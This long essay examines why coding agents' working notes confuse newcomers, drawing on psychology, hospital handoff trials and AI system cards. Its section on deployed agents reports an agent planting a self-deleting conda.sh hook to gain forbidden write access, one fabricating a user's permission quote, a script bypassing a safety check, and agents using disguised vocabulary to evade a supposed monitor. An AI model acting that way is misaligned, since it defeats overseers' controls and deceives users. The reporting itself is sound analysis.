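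Directors also described each figure afresh for the new matcher and let the short name develop again. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark looked for remarks that handed over an existing label, such as "Let's call this one stair climber from now on", and found none. Their practice with the previous matcher saved directors about ten words per figure in the first round with the new one and very little after that. Two people in conversation can rebuild their shorthand this way, but someone reading the notes alone needs the definitions written down.

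In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins and colleagues extended the design to several changes of partner. They put 92 people into 23 groups of four, and each person played a typed game with each of the other three in turn. A coloured avatar showed who the current partner was. Descriptions grew longer at each change of partner, as in 1992. But the first description people gave a new partner became shorter from one partner to the next, as if they increasingly expected the whole group to share their labels.

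In this game, that expectation was partly correct, because each new partner had been describing the same four shapes with somebody else and the labels within a group converged. The researchers acknowledge that practice could explain some of the shortening. An agent that behaved similarly might, after explaining its labels to two reviewers, explain less to a third who had spoken to neither. Nobody in this experiment was in that third reviewer's position, because every partner had already played.

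Notes often have informed and uninformed readers at the same time. A pull request, for example, may go to both the user who set the task and a colleague who knows nothing about it. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Yoon and Brown-Schmidt in which speakers gave longer descriptions when a listener had not helped develop the labels. People can therefore write for the least informed member of an audience, at least when they know that person is there.

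### When speakers expect too much

Speakers don't always adjust so well. In *The Effect of Information Overlap on Communication Effectiveness*, Wu and Keysar (2007) taught pairs of people names for unfamiliar shapes. Some pairs learned mostly the same names, while others had few in common. One person in each pair then directed the other to particular shapes, including some whose names only the speaker had learned. Speakers who shared more names with their partner were more likely to use a name the partner didn't know, and this caused confusion.

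Sharing a lot of knowledge with their partners seems to have made Wu and Keysar's speakers less careful about explaining what their partners didn't know. Among the readers of working notes, the returning user is the most likely to be affected by this error, because the user probably knows half of the labels already. An agent that behaved like those speakers would explain less to the user than to a stranger, even about what happened overnight.

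Elizabeth Newton's tapping study, from her 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, is the best-known demonstration of this kind of overconfidence. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and estimate how likely a listener was to recognise it. Tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named very few. People tend to hear the melody in their heads while they tap, but the listener hears only knocks.

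The study is a vivid illustration but weak evidence about written notes. Newton never published it in a journal, and most people know it from retellings. Tapping removes nearly everything that makes a song recognisable, so the gap between expectation and result is likely to be much larger than for a sentence with one undefined label. The usual explanation depends on the experience of hearing a tune in one's head, so it gives us no obvious way to predict what a language model will do.

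### Full words and abbreviations in code

Experiments on program comprehension are closer to a coding agent's work, because the participants read code instead of looking at shapes. In *What's in a Name?*, Lawrie and colleagues (2006) showed programmers the same functions with identifiers (the names of variables and other parts of a program) written as full words, abbreviations or single letters. Programmers understood the full-word versions best, but in many comparisons the difference between full words and abbreviations was not statistically significant.

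Hofmeister and colleagues (2017) found a clearer effect in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*. They asked professional developers to find defects in short pieces of code. The developers were faster when the identifiers were full words than when they were abbreviations or single letters, and abbreviations had no reliable advantage over single letters.

Together, the two experiments favour full words, though they don't show that every abbreviation does harm. A familiar one may not hinder the reader. Others are ambiguous. In *Reanalysis of Empirical Data on Java Local Variables*, Feitelson gives the example of "pos", which can stand for "position" or "positive". He also found "configuration" shortened to "config", "conf" and "cfg". An agent that switches between such forms makes its notes harder to search, because a reviewer who searches for one will miss some of the others.

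Longer names also have drawbacks. Feitelson cites research suggesting that people find them harder to remember, and he quotes the programmers Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike, who considered "numberOfPoints" overkill for a variable used only within one function. Their argument applies when readers can see every use of a variable on one screen, because they can then work out what the name means from the surrounding code.

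Programmers seem to follow this rule loosely. Feitelson analysed about 637,000 local variables from 971 Java projects and grouped them by scope, the stretch of code in which a variable can be used. Single letters made up a third of the names with a scope of two lines or less, but only about 5% of those with a scope of more than 40 lines. Average name length rose from 5.0 to 8.3 letters. The correlation between scope and length was only 0.24, so many programmers depart from the rule. The study did not measure how well anyone understands the names.

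An agent's label can have a far wider scope than any of these variables, since it may turn up days later in a different file. A newcomer who finds it there probably has more difficulty than the participants in the identifier experiments, who could work out what a badly named variable did from the code in front of them. The constructed note contains nothing from which a reader could work out the meaning of "K", the kind of name that programmers mostly reserve for a few lines of code.

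## Hospital trials: structured handoffs and spelled-out abbreviations

At every change of shift, hospital doctors take charge of a ward of partly treated patients, some of whom they have never met. None of the participants in the laboratory studies had to take over a stranger's unfinished work like this. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handoffs a day. Hospitals also record much of what goes wrong afterwards, which makes shift change the best-measured case of a newcomer taking over unfinished work.

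*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shift changes from transfers between units. A patient moves to another unit because their condition has changed, but a shift ends at a set time, whatever the patient's condition. A coding agent may also stop at an arbitrary point, for example because its context window has filled up.

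Even in hospitals, harm is hard to trace to a handoff, because a poor handoff is usually only one of several things that went wrong. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* covers 21,136 emergency visits in Quebec City that ended in hospital admission. About half involved a change of doctor. Patients in that half weren't significantly more likely to die in hospital than the others, though the data fit anything from a 6% lower risk to a 30% higher one. Deaths are a crude measure of handoff quality, so the best-known studies counted errors.

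### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS, the best-studied format for shift handoffs, is named for the initials of its five parts. The middle column of the table follows *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The last column applies the format to the constructed note about the online shop.

| Part | What it contains | Nearest thing in the constructed note |
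|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | A rating: stable, "watcher" (may get worse) or unstable | Nothing; a failing build could be a nuisance or an emergency |
| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, the treatment so far and the current assessment | "B2 still red after the shim revert. Same cause as Tuesday." |
| Action list | Tasks, with deadlines and the person responsible | Nothing |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What is going on and what to do if something foreseeable happens | "Leave K alone until Dana's call", with no reason |
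| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming doctor sums up what they heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks | Nothing, because a file can't hear a reply |

Before anyone gave them a format, doctors often covered the first three parts, though in no fixed order, but rarely the last two. In the Argentine intensive care units that Jorro-Barón and colleagues studied, the receiver summarized what they had heard in about 1% of handoffs before the training.

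The format also requires doctors to say when they have nothing to report. In the main I-PASS study, a to-do list counted as present if the doctor wrote "nothing to do", and a contingency plan counted if the doctor wrote that they expected no problems. When free text doesn't mention a risk, a reader can't tell whether the writer considered and dismissed it or never thought of it.

### Nine hospitals, before and after

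Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards at nine hospitals (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*). At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Nurses searched the medical records five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who didn't know which period an incident came from decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

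| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors) fell by 30%. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the doctors passed on more information in about the same time.

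A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of a programme from anything else that changed over the same period. A hospital might have hired more nurses or bought new software, and staff may take more care when they know someone is counting their mistakes. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether the training had taken place. Most research on handoffs uses a before-and-after design. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies of surgical shift changes, found that 93% of them did.

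The programme is supported by the finding that unpreventable harm stayed about the same, since a general change in how thoroughly nurses reported harm should have affected both preventable and unpreventable harm. But while written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, role play, observation with feedback and a poster campaign, so the study can't show how much the format alone contributed.

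### Results from other hospitals

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022) reports on 32 hospitals, many of which treat adults. The share of spoken handoffs with all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and reported harm from handoffs fell by 47%. The harm figure is less reliable than the counts in the 2014 study. According to Landrigan's *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care* (2024), researchers asked junior doctors each month to estimate how many patients had been harmed by a poor handoff, and 59% responded. Nearly all the doctors on these wards had taken the training, and they may have expected it to work.

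Jorro-Barón and colleagues ran a randomised trial in six children's intensive care units. Each unit adopted I-PASS on a date drawn at random, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with units that hadn't. In 88% of handoffs after the switch, receivers summed up what they had heard. Preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital.

This doesn't rule out a benefit, because the result is compatible with anything from a 26% fall to a 34% rise. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger drop, from 12% to 4.5%. Intensive care units are also unusually careful, so other checks there may catch what a handoff misses. Each patient's handoff took longer, 7.3 minutes instead of 6.0, but the session as a whole did not.

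Other studies also found better handoffs without a measurable gain for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmission rates hadn't changed significantly. In a German trial that McCarthy and colleagues describe, doctors in seven intensive care units received a handoff checklist on a tablet with only brief instructions. The checklist made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or readmissions. Of these studies, the German trial is the most similar to pasting a template into a coding agent's instructions.

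McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderately certain. They started from a lower rating because of the study designs, then raised it, partly because similar methods have worked in fields such as air travel. They also note that the evidence of benefit comes almost entirely from the format's developers, and that neither of the two randomised trials of I-PASS found a significant effect on patients. One of the developers, Christopher Landrigan, co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, according to *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication*. The claim that a fixed format produces more complete handoffs is much better supported, since it held up in a randomised trial and in hospitals that had no part in developing the format.

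The completeness of a handoff can also depend on who is observing it. McCarthy and colleagues cite a review of SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), an older handoff format. Training produced large improvements in how closely people followed the format in classrooms, but only small to moderate improvements on real wards. Similarly, a team that tests a note template on short tasks could overestimate how closely agents will follow it on the fourth day of a real job.

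### How many abbreviations colleagues understand

I-PASS specifies which topics a doctor covers in a handoff, but not how to word them. A handoff can therefore cover every topic and still be full of abbreviations, which audits show hospital staff often misread.

*No BLT*, a review of acronyms in medical records, reports that no participant in a range of studies identified every acronym correctly. In one study, staff interpreted notes from five specialties, and their scores ranged from 55% correct for paediatricians to 72% for oncologists. In another, only 57% of orthopaedic surgeons could accurately interpret acronyms from notes in their own specialty.

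Readers can misinterpret abbreviations even in context. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a Sydney study in which family doctors read the hospital's six most common abbreviations in their original context. Up to 47% of the doctors misinterpreted them. Hospital staff wrote the letters for family doctors and presumably thought the abbreviations were obvious.

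Some abbreviations have several established meanings. *Diagnosis decoded*, a study of German discharge summaries, notes that "CA" can stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or "circa". It also found rare abbreviations used by only one hospital or even one doctor, which no dictionary will contain. These are the closest medical equivalent of an agent's coined labels.

### Spelling the words out

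In *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 60 patients with heart failure to read clinical text with either ten common abbreviations or the same terms spelled out. Each patient saw only one version, so the comparison between groups avoids the main weakness of a before-and-after study. Patients understood 62% of the abbreviations and 95% of the full terms.

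| Abbreviation | Understood | Full term | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrs | 93% | hours | 100% |
| pt | 67% | patient | 100% |
| hx | 43% | history | 100% |
| HTN | 23% | hypertension | 97% |
| HF | 20% | heart failure | 100% |
| MI | 37% | myocardial infarction | 53% |

The trial was small, and twice as many people in the full-term group had a graduate degree. That can hardly explain the result for "HF", which only a fifth of the patients understood even though all of them had heart failure. Clinicians had greatly overestimated how well patients would do, which fits the curse of knowledge.

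Writing out abbreviations helped little in the top and bottom rows of the table. Almost everyone already understood "hrs", so expanding it barely improved comprehension. Many patients don't know the term "myocardial infarction" either and would need "heart attack". Similarly, "the compatibility shim" in working notes would help only partly, because a reviewer may not know what the shim does.

Rewriting text in plainer language can help with such terms. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* found that readers answered 82% of questions correctly with reports simplified by ChatGPT, compared with 62% with the originals. A model can simplify a finished report because medical terms have public meanings, but it would need access to the session or the repository to explain "K" to a newcomer.

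### Banned abbreviations

Hospitals have also tried banning abbreviations. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, drew up a short list that staff must not use. It includes "U" for units, which a reader can mistake for a zero, and "QD" for once daily, which looks like "QOD", every other day. As with "the shim", a reader can misunderstand these abbreviations without realizing it.

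*Joint Commission warns of abbreviations to avoid* (2004) reports that the Commission urged hospitals to stop using the abbreviations entirely by the end of that year. In a public consultation that drew 5,227 responses, more than 80% of respondents supported a list, according to the Joint Commission's *"Do Not Use" List*. But inspectors kept finding the abbreviations in medication orders. *Adding to 'do not use' list requirement is dropped* puts non-compliance at 27%, among the most frequent problems in the Commission's surveys.

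One hospital group in that article had put the list on screen savers, patient charts and laminated cards, but still found compliance a challenge. It had corrected the problem at a hospital with electronic records. Similarly, doctors in the discharge-letter study used fewer abbreviations once software prompted them to expand the ones they typed. Both are before-and-after observations, but they suggest that checking for abbreviations as people write works better than relying on them to remember a rule.

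A more basic limitation of a banned list for coding agents is that someone must know the offending terms in advance. A team could ban "cfg", but nobody could have banned "the shim" before the agent coined it. A check for coined labels would have to look for any name used in the notes without a definition.

### What could carry over to coding agents

Fixed fields are the easiest part of I-PASS to copy. An empty field for contingency plans is a more specific prompt than a general instruction to write clearly. But an agent could fill in every field and still use shorthand, such as "fix B2" under actions.

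Contingency plans may matter more for agents than for doctors, because the person who could answer a question is often asleep or in a meeting. In the constructed case, the agent could have left a note that a successor could act on at three in the morning: "Don't run the script that replaces the access keys until Dana confirms that no unfinished orders need the old ones. If a restart would trigger the script, don't restart."

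The receiver's synthesis, or read-back, is harder to transfer to coding agents because it relies on the outgoing doctor still being in the room to correct mistakes. It is a stronger check than the "okay" that matchers gave in the reference games, since a listener can say "okay" after misunderstanding. Before changing anything, a successor agent could write down what it believes the state of the work to be and what it would do next. Someone who knows the actual state has to check this account, so read-back is most useful while the predecessor's session is still open. Including the next action is important because a model can repeat "leave K alone" without knowing what K is. No trial has isolated the effect of read-back, and in Argentina it became routine without a measurable fall in harm.

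Several things that make hospital handoffs work are missing when an agent leaves notes in a file. Doctors talk as well as write, and the incoming doctor can interrupt. The conversation lasts a few minutes per patient and usually covers a single shift, while an agent's notes may cover several days. Most importantly, both doctors have years of similar training, so a short patient summary can rely on a lot of shared knowledge. The experiments with successor agents test more directly whether structured notes help a newcomer to a codebase.

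Software teams can enforce a handoff format more easily than hospitals can. Hospitals needed workshops, coaching and posters to get doctors to use five headings, and in 32 hospitals with outside mentors, only two thirds of spoken handoffs included all five. The harness around a coding agent can keep a session open until every field is filled in, though an entry like "same cause as Tuesday" would pass this check as easily as a real diagnosis.

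## What has been seen in deployed coding agents

Laboratory experiments and hospital trials can suggest how a coding agent's notes might fail a newcomer, but they can't show whether this happens in practice. The most direct evidence comes from system cards, in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities and their safety tests. Researchers have also studied files and pull requests in public code repositories. All of this evidence is observational, with no controlled experiments and often no counts.

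### Notes that assume the reader was there

The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave in April to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's staff, who had been using early versions since February, found that the model sometimes wrote in a dense, terse style, as if the reader shared its context. Its notes in code and pull requests tended to mention details that a reader wouldn't have. The constructed note about the online shop has the same problem, but people may still be reading notes in code and pull requests years later.

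Some users found the style fast to read and compared it to working with a highly competent peer, while others found it hard to unpack. Anthropic doesn't report who was in which group. Given the experiments with overhearers, the satisfied readers may have been those who had followed the work, though a difference in expertise could also explain the split. If the first explanation is right, a developer who asks only the person who set the task will hear that the notes are fine.

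The model was most useful on long, unattended tasks, which also leave a reader with the most to catch up on. Engineers could give it an objective and come back many hours later, which early testers said they had never been able to do before. People who worked alongside it at the keyboard saw less benefit. Several engineers said the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work, since its mistakes were subtler and took longer to verify. Its writing style could make checking harder.

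A subagent has even less context than a returning user, because it starts with only the instructions it receives. Some of Anthropic's staff saw Mythos Preview explain trivial things to its subagents at length while leaving out context they needed. It seems more likely that the model misjudged what context the subagents already had than that it was only saving effort, because a writer who only wanted to save words would have cut the trivial explanations first.

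The model gave a similar explanation when Anthropic let it read internal discussions about its behaviour and asked it to describe its own habits. It wrote, "I'm modelling a reader who already knows what I know, and that's frequently nobody". It added that it could usually fix the problem on request, but that "the default keeps snapping back".

This diagnosis closely matches the textbook description of the curse of knowledge, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The model had just read its users' complaints, and the idea is common in writing advice, so it could have produced the diagnosis without any insight into how it writes. Different instances gave consistent answers, but they had presumably read the same discussions. Anthropic also warns that the model tends to give overly neat accounts of itself.

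The company found that prompting could change the style, but it doesn't describe the prompts or report the size of the effect. If the default style does return, as the model wrote, the instruction would have to stay in the context window throughout the session, including after compaction.

Anthropic asks readers to treat all these impressions as illustrative. They come from staff in various roles, each working in a particular setting, and the company warns that even its confident statements about the model's behaviour might not hold in other settings.

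### What users said about later models

The complaint came up again with a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. One of the main themes in feedback from pilot users inside and outside the company was that the model's writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it volunteered less explanation of ongoing work. The missing explanations may be the bigger problem for a reviewer who arrives mid-task, since a reader can at least ask about an unclear note.

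Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that pilot users complained about overconfident claims, which the model often followed with theatrical retractions, and about over-dramatic phrasing. Dense writing is not among the themes it lists. A reviewer who arrives between an overconfident claim and its retraction will understand the note but believe something false. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models.

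These reports suggest some improvement since June, but a list of themes is only a rough measure. A complaint can drop off the list because users got used to the style, or because they began complaining about a more annoying habit instead. The November report is also part of a product announcement, where a company has an incentive to mention favourable comments.

### A note from a real session

System cards mostly describe working notes without printing them. The Mythos 5 card does print one, from a test of the model's abilities in which the agent lacked permission to edit the files it had been told to change. The agent added a script to a system file called conda.sh. The next time that file ran with elevated permissions, the script would give the agent access to its working folder and then delete itself. The agent also left a note in a memory file, instructing any later session that found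 the folder writable to install the solution directly and "remove the conda.sh hook".

This note is much better than "B2 still red" because it gives a condition, an action and the name of a file that a successor can find. The agent had also marked the script with comments. But the note doesn't give the location of "the solution". The hook is a less obvious problem, because if the script had done its job, the folder would be writable and the script would already be gone, so the successor would be looking for something that no longer existed. A reader of the constructed note has the same problem with the shim.

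Anthropic includes the episode as an example of the model working around a restriction. The agent described the script openly in its final message, and because both texts were clear, a reviewer could have seen what it had done and objected. Clear text doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which the agent needed a user's approval before deleting something and supplied a quotation in which the user gave permission. A colleague would have had no trouble understanding that record, even though the user had never written the quoted words.

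### Reasoning text that became hard to read

The reports on reasoning text are more detailed than those on notes. In the June card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret. It was often full of jargon or written like a telegram, and in rare cases whole passages were almost completely illegible.

The company noticed the problem while reviewing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had other models summarise them. Researchers then checked the summaries and some of the transcripts. In a few kinds of task, the model's reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis during long attempts.

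The worst case was a card puzzle. The model began in ordinary language, but in most attempts with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic printed an extreme example, a dense run of hyphens, arrows, card symbols and skulls with a German swear word in it. A reader can still pick out some coined labels. The model calls one set of cards "THE-TRIANGLE" and lists the three cards in brackets, so a reader can tell what the label refers to, but not why it matters. It calls the jack of diamonds "THE-NEW-CANCER", which must mean that the card is causing trouble, but the passage doesn't explain what the earlier "cancer" was.

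We would expect a gradual decline like this if the model were imitating its own recent text. Training probably contributed too. It rewarded the model for solving puzzles, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it penalized unreadable text.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models from several companies and concluded that reinforcement learning often makes their reasoning illegible to both people and other models. The final answers remained perfectly readable. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

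Jose also tested whether the illegible parts helped the model. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that it was using the rest. But among several attempts at the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to be right. The illegible text may therefore be a private notation that helps the model, a by-product of training that has little effect, or some mixture. Similarly, a label that puzzles the reader may still be useful to the agent that coined it.

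Claude models were the exception in Jose's study because their reasoning stayed readable. Mythos 5, a later Claude model, sometimes produced reasoning that was hard to read, although most of its reasoning was far more readable than the card puzzle example.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "vantage", "overshadow" and "disclaim" in ways that don't match their English meanings. As with "the shim", a reader can easily misunderstand these words without noticing, which is unlikely with a row of skulls.

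### Measurements across models

Anthropic also scores its models for illegible thinking, which it defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". An investigator model runs the tested model through many simulated scenarios, including some coding tasks on real but isolated computers. Another model then scores the transcripts.

| Model tested | Investigations per model | Model that gave the scores | Illegible thinking |
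|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 2,900 | Mythos Preview | Clearly higher than in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | About 3,200 | Mythos 5 | Higher than in Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | About 4,100 | Mythos 5 | Slightly higher than in Opus 5, lower than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

Reasoning in the newer models is therefore easier to follow than in Mythos 5, but still harder than in Opus 4.8. The worst behaviour, the drift into dense notation, may have gone. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about one and a half million training attempts for Opus 5 and did not see it. The closest cases were single words in a foreign script inside otherwise coherent reasoning. The attempts came from the final phase of training, which was a sensible place to look because the card-puzzle example in Mythos 5 came from the same phase.

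The scores are an imperfect measure for our purposes because the reader is a model with access to the transcript. It can look back to find out what a label means, which a newcomer with only the notes can't do. From July onwards, the scorer was Mythos 5 itself, the model whose own reasoning had been so dense, and it may find such text easier to follow than a person would.

Opus 5's thinking was less legible than Opus 4.8's, but it was also less often unfaithful, meaning that it contained fewer surprises for someone who had seen only what the model told the user. Legibility therefore needs its own measure, because a developer who tracked only one of the two would have got the wrong idea about the other.

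This evidence doesn't show that the model's notes are unreadable. In the long training attempts, Mythos 5 typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person, and the final answers in Jose's study were also readable. Models evidently treat reasoning and visible text differently. But a model may still write a grammatical sentence containing a label that it coined in its reasoning, where the reader never saw it. Although nobody has traced labels from reasoning into visible text, such carryover would explain how a model that writes fluent English can leave notes that nobody else understands.

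### Which reader the model has in mind

Anthropic's tests of models' internal activity, as opposed to their text, give some evidence about whom a model is writing for. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes represented its task as something a grader would score, but almost never wrote this down. These representations affected how it communicated, for example by leading it to emphasise in words that it was complying with its instructions. Anthropic saw less of this in deployment than in training.

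At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 also mentioned a grader in most of its longer coding attempts, even though the prompts had not told it about one. Anthropic reports that the rate then stayed roughly constant. This gives some support to the conjecture that models learn to write for whoever scores them. It doesn't show that graders caused the dense notes, since a model that writes to score well might just as easily explain too much.

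Anthropic studied Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While the model was writing notes for its own later sessions, the descriptions mentioned "self-preservation". Anthropic does not consider this worrying in itself, partly because the wording was detached and expressed no wish to survive. The result matters for legibility because the model may be treating a memory file as a message to itself. If so, it may write more tersely there, as Fussell and Krauss's participants did when they wrote descriptions for themselves.

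One word is weak evidence for that conclusion. The descriptions are themselves a model's interpretation, and most came from an early version of Opus 5, in transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

### Context files in public repositories

Researchers outside the AI companies can study only what agents and their users make public. Much of that is context files, which contain standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories. The files were difficult to read, and developers maintained them much like configuration code, through frequent small additions.

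Most of the files covered the code itself. About 70% gave implementation details, 68% described the architecture and 62% gave commands for building and running the software. Only 14.5% mentioned security. A newcomer can learn from such a file how the project works, but probably not what an agent did recently.

The finding about readability is less relevant than it sounds because the study used the Flesch reading ease formula, which rewards the short words and short sentences that make up most shorthand. The formula takes 206.835 and subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence and 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier text. The constructed note has 17 words, three sentences and about 24 syllables, so it scores about 82, which is usually interpreted as easy reading, suitable for a child of about twelve. Although a low score can show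 that a file is hard to read, a high score doesn't show that anyone can understand it.

How a file grows matters more. Small additions leave it with lines from many days, each probably clear to whoever had just dealt with the problem. People write many of these lines, but agents also add their own. Anthropic describes a case in which an automatic safety check was out of service, and a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages. It saved the workaround as a skill file, a set of instructions for later sessions.

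### Pull requests and how reviewers respond

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84% of them and merged 55% of those without further changes. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether the pull request descriptions were clear, because a maintainer can accept a change after reading the code and ignoring the description.

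*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compares the pull request descriptions written by five coding agents, using AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Each agent had a distinct style, and the agents also differed in how much reviewers engaged, how quickly they responded and how often they merged the changes. Style may have caused some of these differences, but the agents also write different code and attract different users, and a comparison between agents can't separate these effects.

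In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong and colleagues checked whether pull request descriptions matched the code, and found serious mismatches in 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). The most common mismatch was a description that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Maintainers merged 28% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the others, and took more than three times as long over them. Reviewers seem to notice when a description is wrong, or at least when something is wrong with the pull request.

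None of these studies asked a newcomer to read a description and explain what it meant. They also cover finished pull requests, which agents write for a reviewer. A progress file written partway through the job has no obvious reader and often never reaches a public repository. If agents write more clearly when they expect an audience, evidence from public pull requests will overstate how clear their working notes are.

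### Runs that developed their own vocabulary

A few reports describe agents or projects that developed their own vocabulary. While debugging a faulty system of several agents, Mythos Preview got into the habit of calling stopped helpers dead. It said that "researcher-1 died" and warned new helpers about what to do before dying. When Anthropic's staff asked it to reflect on this, the model called the description accurate but the tone off. The words are easy to follow, but the case shows how vocabulary can spread, since one agent's metaphor became part of the next agent's starting instructions.

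The June card reports that a setup fault placed several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder while they were working on mathematical problems, and they began to shut down each other's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for certain keywords. They gave processes misleading names and adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed this in only one case. Unlike agents using ordinary shorthand, these agents were trying not to be understood. But a reviewer who arrived mid-task and found unfamiliar words in the record could not have told from the words alone whether they were shorthand or an attempt at disguise.

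People also coin such vocabularies. In January 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge published Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents at once. Its "Mayor" coordinates the work, its "polecats" are temporary workers and its "Refinery" merges their changes. These names are at least as odd as anything in the constructed note, but Yegge explained them when he introduced the system, so newcomers can look them up.

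### How common it is, and whether long sessions make it worse

Reports from Anthropic's users show that the problem occurs in real work, but not how often. Anthropic writes that the model "sometimes" defaults to the dense style and that its notes "tend to" mention missing details, without saying how many notes anyone looked at. It has published no rate for notes that a newcomer couldn't follow, though it could probably produce one. The company automatically monitors most of its internal traffic and reports, for instance, that Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

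User complaints are a poor measure of how often notes are confusing. People are more likely to mention a confusing note than a clear one, which would make the problem look more common than it is. But someone who reads "the shim" and thinks of the wrong shim won't know to complain until something breaks, and may not blame the note even then. We don't know which error is larger. Any estimate would also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic released several models between April and November and users described their writing differently.

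The effect of session length is even harder to establish. The card puzzle is the only case here in which anyone saw text get worse as an attempt went on, and that was reasoning text in the task where the problem was most extreme. Jose's finding about harder questions doesn't settle the matter, because a hard question may produce unusual reasoning for reasons unrelated to length. Anthropic's automated tests can't settle it either, because Anthropic lists very long sessions and teams of agents among their blind spots. It also notes that compaction can change how a model behaves.

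Even if agents' notes clearly became harder to follow over real sessions, the cause would be difficult to identify. By the fourth day an agent has more past events to refer to than on the first, and it may have left the hardest part of the job until last. Either could make its notes harder to follow without any change in how it writes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need notes from different stages of many sessions, on tasks of similar difficulty, and readers who had seen none of the work.

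## Takeover experiments: what notes save a successor agent

Several research teams have interrupted one agent, given its unfinished work to another, and varied what the second agent knew about the first one's session. Unlike the reports on deployed agents, these experiments use readers who did not see the earlier work being done, and compare those who got notes with those who got none.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) reports the experiment most directly relevant to working notes. The paper uses "handoff debt" to mean the effort a successor agent spends rediscovering what its predecessor had already found.

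### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source projects, with tests that check whether a fix works. KC and Budathoki drew 75 tasks at random from those rated at between 15 minutes and four hours of work. A small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, started each task as the predecessor. They then interrupted its runs at up to three points:

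- after its first edit to the source code (75 runs)
- after the first result from a test or similar check following an edit (75 runs)
- after its first edit following a failed check (31 runs)

This produced 181 handoff points. At each one, they froze the repository so that every successor started with identical files. The successor also got the original task description and one of four "views" of the earlier work:

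- **Repository only:** no information beyond the files.
- **Raw trace:** the log of the predecessor's commands, edits, failed attempts and their results.
- **Summary notes:** an account in ordinary prose, which the predecessor's model wrote from that log.
- **Structured notes:** a form with 14 fixed fields. Software filled in half of them from the logs and files, and the model wrote the rest.

| Fields filled in by software | Fields written by the model |
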